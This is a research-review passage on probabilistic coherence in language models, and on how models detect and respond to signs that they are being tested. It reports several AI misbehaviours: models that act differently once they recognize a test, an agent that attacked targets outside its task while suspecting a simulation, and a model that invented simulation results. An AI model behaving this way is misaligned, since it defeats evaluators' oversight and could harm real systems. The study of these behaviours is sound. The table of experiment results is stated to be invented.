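Most of the evidence that trained networks update like Bayesians comes from small models and artificial sequences. To test full-sized language models, researchers usually ask for several probabilities and check whether they are consistent with each other. The probabilities are far more consistent when a model can see its earlier replies and reason before it answers. But few of these experiments use evidence that the model considered improbable beforehand, so they provide little evidence about how it would respond to a rare sign that it is being tested.

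### Dutch books across conversations

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal looked for Dutch books in three language models' answers to ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions about politics, economics and technology. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B for the probabilities of related events in 30 scenarios. Ten scenarios paired an event with its negation, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. Ten reworded a question without changing its meaning. The other ten used a series of six thresholds, where a stricter threshold should never get a higher probability than a looser one.

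When each question had its own conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations more than half the time. Gemini gave a 35 per cent probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88 per cent probability that it would not. A bookmaker who sold Gemini tickets that each pay $1 on both outcomes would collect $1.23 and pay out $1. Gemini also gave a 60 per cent probability that Russia would control at least 70 per cent of the Donbas by the end of October, but an 80 per cent probability that it would control at least 75 per cent. If Gemini sold a ticket on the first proposition and bought one on the second at those prices, it would lose at least 20 cents.

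When the models answered the same questions in one conversation, with their earlier answers still visible, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10 per cent and Gemma broke a rule in only one of the 30 scenarios. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary probability rules but lack a common representation that persists across conversations.

The rates for separate conversations probably overstate the problem. The test counts any difference, however small, as a violation, and the models chose their answers partly at random. A model that sometimes answers 30 per cent and sometimes 35 per cent to an identical question would often fail the rewording test too. Some pairs also don't match exactly. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, and if Elon Musk resigned as Tesla's chief executive, he would be neither "removed" nor still in the job. But these flaws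 do not explain a gap as large as the one for Taiwan.

All of these are one-time Dutch books, because the model learns nothing between questions. They still matter for testing how a model updates. Suppose a tester asks the refund assistant in one conversation what it would pay for a called-off bet on a simulation, and in another conversation shows it the "Test Customer" record and asks for its price again. If the answers are 90 and 50 cents, some of the difference may be ordinary variation between conversations. The tester can ask each question many times to estimate that variation, then compare the averages.

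Other researchers measure how large the inconsistencies are. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* proposes a measure based on the profit an arbitrageur could make, for example when a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election. Li and Sreedhar's *Outcome-free arbitrage audits and coherence repairs for LLM forecasters* (2026) belongs to the same line of work. Such audits can start before the outcomes are known, but comparing forecasts on related questions again tests only whether a model's probabilities are consistent at one time.

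*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models deviate from probability theory in systematic ways that resemble human errors. When the researchers repeated a question, the models' answers varied most at middling probabilities and less toward either extreme, as people's answers do.

### Updating with and without reasoning

Filbry and colleagues tested updating separately, in two games. In 20 Questions, a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, it judges how well each candidate animal fits all the answers so far. The researchers also ask the model how likely each answer, taken on its own, would be for each animal, and combine these probabilities by Bayes' rule. They then check whether the two results agree, so a model with false beliefs about animals could still score perfectly.

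The other game, ProteinWorld, gives the model everything it needs for a Bayesian update: a list of eight invented proteins, a prior, the statistical properties of each protein and the results of up to six experiments. The model must then report the probability of each protein. In the simple version, an exact formula gives the correct answer.

Without reasoning, all five models in the study diverged substantially from Bayes' rule after a few observations in both games. This divergence also affected what they chose to investigate. By the end, they assigned the right answer a probability that was, on average, over 30 percentage points lower than the one assigned by a Bayesian agent that chose its own questions or experiments.

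In a smaller example with four proteins and equal prior probabilities, one measurement left only two proteins plausible. The correct probabilities were 96.7 and 3.3 per cent, but Gemma-4-31B gave 64.3 and 35.7 per cent. With reasoning turned on, it worked through the formula and got the correct figures. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, the three models tested with reasoning stayed close to the correct probabilities however many experiments they had seen. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off before the calculation was complete.

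Reasoning also helped in 20 Questions, where Gemma-4-31B remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The researchers read probabilities from the model's output layer when it did not reason but asked for them in words when it did, which could explain part of the improvement. The task is also easier than interpreting a placeholder address, because most answers rule an animal in or out, whereas the address is uncertain evidence.

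The hard version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this and correctly proposed estimating the answer by random simulation. When it couldn't run code, it invented the simulation's results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations. When it could run code, it wrote and ran a correct simulation. The table compares its answers, as percentages, with the correct ones for an example with four proteins.

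| Protein | Correct | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0 | 37.2 | 10.2 | 54.6 |
| Glycorectin | 21.6 | 21.4 | 0.8 | 45.4 |
| Luminase | 16.2 | 14.8 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1 | 26.6 | 84.7 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are particularly harmful if more evidence will follow, because an agent that conditionalized from these figures could never raise the probability of Luminase or Somatoplexin above zero. Their combined probability should have been 42 per cent.

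ProteinWorld shows that a model can calculate a posterior when someone gives it a prior and the probability of each observation. The refund assistant receives neither, so it has to make its own estimate of how often test records appear in real databases. Even a model that calculates perfectly could use one estimate before seeing the record and another afterwards.

The observations were not especially rare either. In Gemma's example, by direct calculation, the stated prior gave about a 4 per cent chance of a measurement that low or lower. In 20 Questions, a sequence of answers can be improbable even though no single answer is surprising. Ten answers that each have a probability of one half form a sequence with a probability of less than one in a thousand. A model could handle all ten well and still respond badly to a single observation with a probability of one in a thousand. The researchers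 also removed any animal whose fit with the answers fell below 0.2, which excluded the least probable hypotheses from the comparison.

A small addition to this kind of test would make it more informative. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, also compare a model's reported posterior with one built from its own probabilities, using four fixed hypotheses. To build that posterior, a researcher multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Adding up the products gives the model's own credence in the evidence:

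$$P(E) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i).$$

The researcher can then sort the updates by this number and see whether errors grow as the evidence becomes less probable, without querying the model again. Filbry and colleagues could do the same for 20 Questions, but they report averages by number of questions asked.

*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* tests a related requirement, the law of total probability. Under this law, an estimate for a whole population should equal the weighted average of the estimates for its parts. The models often violated it, and combining their estimates for the parts worked better than asking about the whole. So if the assistant's overall credence in a simulation conflicts with the weighted average of its credences for different kinds of record, a developer should not assume that the overall figure is better.

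*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures how closely changes in a model's credences follow the evidence it receives, and finds that larger and more capable pre-trained models agree more closely with Bayes' theorem. It also warns that coherent updating makes it harder to conceal information from a model. Developers may therefore find it harder to run tests unnoticed as models improve.

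### Drift and the order of evidence

It is possible to test how a model updates without asking it for a prior. Suppose a model predicts a series of coin tosses whose order carries no information, which statisticians call an exchangeable series. Its current probability of heads on the next toss should equal its current probability of heads on any later toss. In general, if Z is the value observed at each step,

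$$\mathbb{E}(Z_{n+1} \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n) = \mathbb{E}(Z_{n+k} \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n) \quad \text{for every } k \ge 1.$$

The martingale property is the reflection condition applied to a series. A model violates this property if it gives heads a probability of 0.60 on the next toss, but an average of 0.65 on the toss after that, weighted by its own predictions for the next toss. The model then expects to change its mind in a known direction, and a bookmaker can profit from that.

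Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, developed checks based on this property and found violations in experiments with coin tosses and normally distributed numbers. They do not regard every deviation as harmful, so their checks concentrate on the consequences of the property that matter in practice, rather than on finer features of a model's predictions, such as skewness, that it also constrains but that seldom matter.

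Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), reached a more favourable conclusion. The models they tested often started with a poor prior about a biased coin, but broadly followed Bayesian updating as they saw more tosses. The two findings are compatible, since a model can update by roughly the right amount and still drift enough for a statistical test to detect. In both sets of experiments, the individual observations were ordinary, although a run of them, such as repeated heads, might be surprising.

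The drift may also fade. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) had a model answer a multiple-choice question repeatedly, adding each sampled answer to its input and recording the probabilities it gave the options. The probabilities drifted at first and then settled. Giving the model an answer to start from made them settle sooner. Fine-tuning the model with a penalty for inconsistency reduced the drift without making the answers less accurate.

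Such a penalty comes closer to training for coherence than ordinary training does, because it compares a model's predictions before and after an input. But the inputs are the model's own sampled answers, so an answer to which the model assigns a probability of one in a thousand will seldom appear. Training on those samples would leave the model's response to rare observations almost as unconstrained as before.

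The order of the evidence matters too. According to Filbry and colleagues, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (Chlon et al., 2025) found that models are Bayesian only on average over different orderings of the same evidence. Suppose the assistant's credence that it is in a simulation should be 0.8 after it reads a customer record, but is 0.9 if the placeholder address comes at the top and 0.7 if it comes at the bottom. The average is correct if the two arrangements are equally common, but the assistant sees only one in any given run, and a bookmaker who knows which one can profit from the error. A tester who always inserts the address in the same place might mistake this effect for a general tendency to overreact or underreact.

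Other researchers have trained models to follow Bayes' rule directly. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models to make Bayesian updates in sequential tasks. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) qualifies its claim in the title, since better updating cannot make up for flaws in a model's initial beliefs.

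Developers can also leave the updating to ordinary software. A system called BED-LLM uses a language model only to estimate how likely an answer would be under each hypothesis, then combines the probabilities itself. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt this system for 20 Questions and found that recent models did about as well when they handled the whole process by reasoning. But the study measured success at identifying the animal, which doesn't require coherent probabilities. The external software also keeps an explicit record of the current credences, which a later conversation can use.

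### Accurate predictors that update incoherently

Reason and colleagues, who proved the theorem on the largest sure loss, also measured incoherence in trained predictors of many kinds, though not in language models. They draw possible new data from a model's own predictions, update the model on each draw and record how its prediction of a target changes. For a yes-or-no target, their incoherence ratio is

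$$\Psi = \frac{(\text{average change})^2}{\text{variance of the changes}}.$$

A coherent model may change its prediction a lot after any one draw, but the changes average to zero, so Ψ is zero. If Ψ is 1, the predictable part of the change is as large as the part that depends on the data. The general version applies the same idea to targets with many possible values.

The predictors included TabPFN, a transformer that reads a table of examples and predicts missing entries without further training. Like a language model, it updates by reading more input. For comparison, the researchers also tested a Laplace approximation, which replaces the exact Bayesian posterior with a bell-shaped curve around the best-fitting parameters. The table summarizes the results on five classification datasets. Lower ranks mean more accurate predictions. The two versions of TabPFN prepare the data differently.

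| Model | Median Ψ | Range of Ψ | Median rank for accuracy, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian logistic regression | 0.000 | 0.000–0.000 | 4 |
| Full Laplace approximation | 0.004 | 0.001–0.007 | 4 |
| TabPFN, without its usual data preparation | 0.071 | 0.046–0.190 | 2 |
| TabPFN, with its usual data preparation | 0.126 | 0.054–0.425 | 2 |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 0.273 | 0.145–0.339 | 6 |
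| Nearest neighbours | 0.883 | 0.734–0.927 | 8 |

One of the two versions of TabPFN was the most accurate model on seven of the eight datasets, which included three regression datasets. But on every classification dataset, its Ψ was at least ten times that of the full Laplace approximation, so good predictions do not guarantee coherent updating. There is less evidence about TabPFN than about the other models, because the researchers ran it on only one split of each dataset. Their separate statistical test never rejected the hypothesis that TabPFN is coherent, but they estimate that rejecting it would usually have taken more than the 128 updates they ran.

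Ψ says little about rare observations, as a direct calculation for the refund assistant shows. Suppose its credence in a simulation moves to q if the "Test Customer" record appears and to r if it does not. Let e be its credence that the record will appear, and let d be the error in q, with no error in r. Then

$$\Psi = \frac{e}{1-e}\left(\frac{d}{q-r}\right)^2.$$

If q is 0.5, r is 0.05 and d is 0.4, Ψ is about 0.8 when e is 0.5 but 0.0008 when e is 0.001. Dividing by the variance therefore does not remove the effect of rarity. Values of Ψ are comparable only within a single problem, but here the thousandfold difference comes entirely from e. The method could also miss such a record, because an observation with probability 0.001 has an 88 per cent chance of never appearing in 128 updates drawn from the model's own predictions.

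Reason and colleagues also examined whether incoherence changes decisions. In one experiment, a model had to choose which batch of data to acquire to learn as much as possible about a target. One way to value a batch is to subtract the uncertainty the model expects to have after updating from the uncertainty in its current prediction. Another is to subtract the same amount from the uncertainty in its expected future prediction. A coherent model's current prediction equals its expected future prediction, so both calculations recommend the same batch.

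For the eight approximate models in this experiment, the calculations led to different batches in 26 to 80 per cent of decisions. For an exact Bayesian model, they always led to the same batch. Choosing by the current prediction gave worse results on average. In a simpler regression experiment, an approximate model that chose data by its current prediction learned less than one that acquired data at random, but the same model did almost as well as exact Bayes when it used the expected future prediction.

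Ψ tracked how far incoherence distorted the value of the batches, but not the loss from a changed decision, which depended mainly on the model's accuracy. A network trained by Bayes by backprop and a transformer-based predictor had similar values of Ψ. The network's two calculations disagreed in 80 per cent of decisions, and each disagreement lost 0.030 nats. The predictor's two calculations disagreed in 26 per cent of decisions, and each disagreement lost 0.0035 nats.

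### A different use of "incoherence"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" for something else. Their study, from a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic, asks whether AI systems fail in the same way each time or unpredictably. The researchers divide a model's error into bias, the part that is the same in every run, and variance, the part that changes between runs. They then define

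$$\text{error incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

One study tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on exam questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or acted. The effect of model size differed between experiments.

An assistant can be open to a Dutch book even when this measure is low, and a high value doesn't imply that it is. If an assistant always pays 90 cents before the test record appears and 50 cents afterwards, its prices have no variance, but a bookmaker can exploit it. If the right price is 80 cents and the assistant's prices scatter around 80 cents both before and after the record appears, all of its error is variance, but its average prices agree.

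*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical essay, argues that the measure cannot support broad conclusions about AI risk. Because the measure is a ratio, a model with very small errors counts as highly incoherent if hardly any of the error is bias, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. The essay adds that the small models' bias in one experiment reflected a lack of ability rather than a different goal, so it is poor evidence about how a superintelligent system with harmful goals would fail. It also objects that the study largely assumes away AI systems that deceive their testers. A system that behaved well in every test but badly in real use would make no test errors for the method to classify.

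The research team accepted some of these criticisms in a reply. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreed that parts of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The current version of Anthropic's post still presents the results as some evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. It also acknowledges that measuring bias requires a well-defined correct answer, which limits what the method can show about hidden objectives.

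The study is still useful for comparing a model's prices. Its finding about long reasoning suggests that a single answer may be a poor guide to the model's usual answer, and the study confirms that averaging several answers reduces the variance. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent difference between the earlier and later prices, which is the difference that matters for coherent updating.

### Is a stated probability a price?

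Filbry and colleagues construct their Dutch books by assuming that a model would bet at the probabilities it reports, but they did not offer the models any bets. The reported probabilities might reflect how people usually answer such questions and have little connection with what the models would choose.

Researchers disagree about what a model's probabilities represent. *BASIL* (2025), a study of how models change their probabilities to agree with users, treats them as reported estimates, without assuming that they match anything inside the model. *From Drift to Coherence* instead reads the probabilities of possible answers from the output layer and calls these the model's internal beliefs. The two methods can give different results, so comparing an earlier probability from one with a later probability from the other would not establish incoherence.

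A more direct approach is to test whether a model's choices follow from the probabilities it reports. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this, and separates it from the question of whether the reported beliefs obey the rules of probability, because an agent could sincerely act on inconsistent beliefs. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) also treats incoherent beliefs and inconsistent actions as separate problems.

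A tester could apply this approach to the refund assistant by varying the cost of a human review. If the assistant cares only about this cost and the harm to a real customer, which averages 200 dollars as before, it should order a review whenever the cost is below 200 dollars times its credence that the customer is real. The cutoff is 20 dollars if its credence in a simulation is 0.9, and 100 dollars if that credence is 0.5. An assistant that reports 0.9 but pays 60 dollars for a review is not acting on its reported credence, unless it also values something else, such as a tester's approval.

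Suppose the assistant reports 0.9 before the record appears and 0.5 afterwards, but both its plan and its later behaviour switch at 100 dollars. Its reports are inconsistent, but an opponent who can profit only from its choices cannot exploit it, because those choices are consistent. An assistant could also give consistent reports while its choices change.

A model's reported probability sometimes determines a decision regardless of what happens inside the model. For example, a company's software might skip the review of a customer's case whenever the assistant reports a probability above 0.7. Inconsistent reports then make the company's decisions inconsistent, even if the model would have chosen differently by itself.

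Rounding can also distort reported probabilities when the observation is rare. All the probabilities in Filbry and colleagues' published examples of Dutch books are whole percentages, and none is below 3 per cent. Suppose the assistant's credence in the test record is 0.001 and its credence in "the record and a simulation" is 0.0009. Their ratio is 0.9, but it becomes undefined if the assistant rounds both down to zero, and 1 if it rounds both up to 1 per cent. A tester should therefore ask for the conditional credence directly rather than calculate it from two small reported probabilities.

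## What has been measured when models see signs of a test?

Language models can often tell a test from real use, and some behave differently when they do. Researchers have measured how models respond after a sign of a test appears, but not how much the same models would have paid, before seeing it, for a bet that their environment was simulated.

### How well models recognize tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell benchmark tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test is rated more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real task, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

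Asking a model directly whether it is being tested may lead it to consider a possibility it would otherwise have ignored. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, instead examined the internal activity of six models with public parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They computed the average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt and used it to distinguish real conversations from questions in MASK, a test of honesty. AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of each model. The test questions and the conversations also differ in style and subject, which may account for some of the separation.

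The same models hardly ever mentioned being tested. Another language model graded 3,000 answers to MASK questions from each of them and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent. The internal measure also did not predict which prompts would lead to a mention, as its correlation with mentions stayed below 0.19. But when the researchers shifted the internal activity of four of the models towards the "evaluator" side, mentions generally became more common. In June 2026, Anthropic likewise described rates of evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as "significant, and not always verbalized".

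Anyone looking for a model's later credence therefore has at least two candidates, its internal activity and its words, and they can disagree.

### How often models say so

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported with OpenAI in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. Newer figures vary widely with the setting.

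OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 programming tasks that its employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. For each task, the researchers kept the conversation so far and had a model write the next turn, while another model simulated the responses of its tools. They checked the first model's written reasoning for signs that it thought it was being evaluated. Apollo ran a similar check in six environments designed to provoke deception or sabotage.

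Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test, called Respecting Warnings, checks whether an agent tries to get around an obstacle such as an access restriction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports how often the models said they were being evaluated.

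| Setting | Model | Runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Original Codex traffic | Several models | 0.76% |
| Replayed Codex tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed Codex tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Real use comparable to Respecting Warnings | Six models | 4.6–23.5% |
| Respecting Warnings test | Six models | 57.0–83.7% |
| Apollo's environments, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
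| Apollo's environments, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's environments, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

The replayed tasks were fairly realistic. When OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol a real trajectory next to Astra's replayed one and asked which was real, it picked the replayed one 42.6 per cent of the time. Guessing at random would give 50 per cent. OpenAI considers this comparison more informative than the difference between 9.6 and 0.76 per cent, because the original traffic came from a mixture of models.

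Anthropic instead counts transcripts that score 6 or more out of 10 in an automated audit. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test with a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 36 per cent of transcripts reached that level for Claude Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for the later Mythos 5.2. It objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

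### Whether behaviour changes

Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Infobae notes that the test cases only approximately match the real ones and that six models are a small sample.

A model's belief about the purpose of a test seems to have mattered more than whether it recognized the test. The model succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs where it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent of runs where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its input. The lower rate would be expected if the model took the warning itself for a planted instruction.

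These figures alone could reflect other differences between the runs, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what the agent was told. Telling it that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the correct objective raised the rate substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models.

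*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on one of Anthropic's models that gave a different result. In an environment with a tempting shortcut, peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The post calls the work very tentative, and peralice chose the line because it had seemed especially telling in earlier experiments. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so it may work partly by suggesting an objective.

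Other experiments test whether models behave differently when told their answers might be monitored. Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required setting aside some value, such as sympathy. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models followed the rule more or less often depending on whether they were told this. Averaged over 32 values, the gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points. By contrast, the literature review in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1 per cent, and one by Knecht and colleagues in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour.

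However, a model may also expect monitoring in real use, so a cue about monitoring can change what it expects to happen to it without changing its credence that the customers are real.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated network. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of its task, and it often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. The institute could not tell how much this influenced Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the results are weaker evidence about what it would do to real systems. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then acted outside their scope. If an agent is more willing to exceed its scope when it thinks its environment is simulated, overestimating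 the probability of a simulation can do much more harm than underestimating it.

None of these differences in behaviour is incoherent in itself, because an agent can have good reasons to act differently in situations it believes are different. Hsu and Arnesen's results also suggest that "this is a test" describes the relevant belief too coarsely. Two models could both update to a credence of 0.9 that they are in a simulation and then do opposite things because they disagree about its purpose.

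### What the figures say about rarity

The percentages in the table measure how often models mention being tested, not how often signs of a test appear, since a model can see a sign without mentioning it or suspect a test for no good reason. Still, they show how widely frequencies can differ between settings. Models make such remarks in less than 1 per cent of ordinary Codex traffic and in more than half of the runs of one test.

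Frequency in training can also differ. OpenAI built the Respecting Warnings test after Astra had finished training, so Astra cannot have trained on it, although it may have encountered similar obstacles. Noticeable signs can also become more common during training and use without any change in the environments. OpenAI says that newer models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and artificial data, so an environment that looked realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

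How often tests occur determines what a sign of one should mean. Take the most favourable combination of Infobae's figures, in which a model says it is being evaluated in 83.7 per cent of tests and 4.6 per cent of comparable real tasks. If half of all such tasks are tests, about 95 per cent of the tasks in which it says so really are tests. If only one task in a hundred is a test, the calculation is

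$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.837}{0.01 \times 0.837 + 0.99 \times 0.046} \approx 0.16.$$

Most of its suspicions would then be false alarms, although it would be just as good at distinguishing the two kinds of task. A model that knew how often it was tested would lower its credence accordingly, but a model may have little idea of this. Published results don't include any model's own estimate, made before a task, of the probability that a particular sign will appear, and that probability determines the sure loss.

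### Why detection does not show coherent updating

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one assistant's credence that a task is simulated is 0.9 in every simulated task and 0.2 in every real one, while another's is 0.02 and 0.01. Both have a perfect AUROC of 1, but at most one of them can be right about how likely a simulation is. AUROC also doesn't change if simulations become a hundred times rarer.

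A detector can rank cases well and still give poor probabilities. *HalluScan* (2026) shows this with methods for detecting false statements by language models. The method whose probabilities best matched the observed frequencies had an average error of 0.083 but an AUROC of only 0.527. Another method had the second-highest AUROC, 0.638, but an average error of 0.372.

Accurate later probabilities would not show whether the assistant is coherent, because its earlier prices may disagree with them. An assistant that ignores every sign of a test has an AUROC of only 0.5, but it is still coherent if its earlier prices also didn't depend on those signs.

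Coherence concerns two prices for the same bet, one set before the model sees an input and one set after. Detection scores don't measure the earlier price, because they compare a model's responses to different inputs. Experiments that add a line about a benchmark to the input don't measure it either. They compare the model's responses with and without that line, and any pair of such responses is consistent with some prior.

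### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have elicited a language model's prices for the same bet before and after the model sees a sign of a test. Such a study would be fairly simple to run, and the main difficulty would be making sure that both prices are for the same bet.

In an experiment, the assistant can reasonably conclude that everything it sees is a test, so the bet should concern where a task's environment comes from. A tester could mix simulated environments with cases taken from a company's logs, tell the assistant that software will choose one at random, and let H be the proposition that the chosen environment is simulated. The simulated material could be modeled on *ProbabilityBench* (2026), which uses memos generated from fixed templates by a known random process, so the probability of each answer is known exactly. If the tester generated records in a similar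 way and knew the mixture, they could also calculate the correct price of the bet and so distinguish an incoherent assistant from one that is merely wrong.

Before the task, the tester asks the assistant how many tasks in 10,000 will contain a "Test Customer" record. The answer gives the assistant's credence e that the record will appear, and asking for a count avoids rounding a small probability to zero. The tester also asks for p, the most the assistant would pay for a one-dollar bet on H that is called off if the record doesn't appear. Once the record has appeared, the tester asks for q, the lowest price at which the assistant would sell that bet. If q is below p, the assistant's sure loss per dollar staked is e(p − q), provided it will also buy the bookmaker's side bet at the price implied by e.

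The result depends on which prices the tester asks for. In theory, an agent buys and sells at one price, but a cautious assistant might buy for at most 85 cents and sell for at least 95. That margin would protect it from a bookmaker even if its credence fell by a few points. To look for errors in the other direction, the tester reverses the trades and asks for the assistant's selling price beforehand and its buying price afterwards.

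Mentioning the record in advance could make the assistant suspicious when such a record appears. The tester can hide the earlier question among similar questions about 20 other features, and can ask a control group only the later question. If the two groups answer the later question with different prices, the earlier question has changed what the experiment was supposed to measure.

The tester should run the experiment both within one conversation and across separate ones, because the models that Filbry and colleagues tested were much more consistent when they could see their earlier answers. The tester should also vary how often the sign appears, while keeping the share of simulations among tasks with the sign at 90 per cent. The following results are invented, and the prices are averages. In every case, the tester tells the assistant the true frequency.

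| Frequency of the record | Credence e | Earlier price p | Later price q, same conversation | Later price q, separate conversation | Sure loss, same conversation | Sure loss, separate conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.86 | 0 | 2 cents |
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | $0.88 | $0.87 | $0.62 | 0.02 cents | 0.52 cents |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | $0.85 | $0.83 | $0.45 | 0.002 cents | 0.04 cents |

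In the separate conversations, the gap between the prices grows from 4 cents to 40 as the record becomes rarer, while the sure loss falls from 2 cents to 0.04. A tester who reported only the sure loss would conclude that the assistant handles rare signs best. In the last two rows, the assistant's credence in the record is also higher than the frequency it was told, which is inaccurate but doesn't make its prices for H incoherent.

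Random variation could produce the smallest of these gaps. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 cents and the tester asks each question in 100 independent conversations, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 2.1 cents. The 4-cent gap is then weak evidence of a real difference, but the gaps of 26 and 40 cents are much stronger evidence. The losses in the table are certain only if the assistant always trades at its average prices. If its prices vary from run to run, the bookmaker may profit only on average.

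At the lowest frequency, the tester would probably have to insert the record instead of waiting for it, which the assistant may notice. These runs also vary only the frequency the assistant is told, so they cannot show how rarity in training affects it. To test that, the tester could train copies of an open model on the same kind of task, putting the record in one task in ten for one copy and one in 10,000 for another, and then ask every copy the same questions. A second bet, on what the simulation is meant to test, would show whether the assistant's beliefs about the objective are also consistent.

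The strongest evidence of exposure to a sure loss would be a gap within a single conversation that always goes in the same direction, exceeds the variation between repeated answers, and appears in the bets the assistant accepts as well as the probabilities it reports. A gap that appears only across conversations would be weaker evidence, because a bookmaker could exploit it only by trading in both, and the losses would fall on one agent only if the conversations shared an account.

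If the earlier and later prices agreed at every frequency, that would be evidence against exposure, even if both were far from the correct 90 cents. Agreement within one conversation might mean only that the assistant repeats its earlier answer. Repeating it is enough to defeat the bookmaker, but in ordinary use nobody asks for the earlier answer, so the separate conversations are better evidence of how the assistant would respond to a record it came across at work. If the earlier price changes by 30 cents whenever the tester rewords the question, the experiment provides no evidence for or against exposure, because the assistant has no stable earlier price for the later one to contradict.
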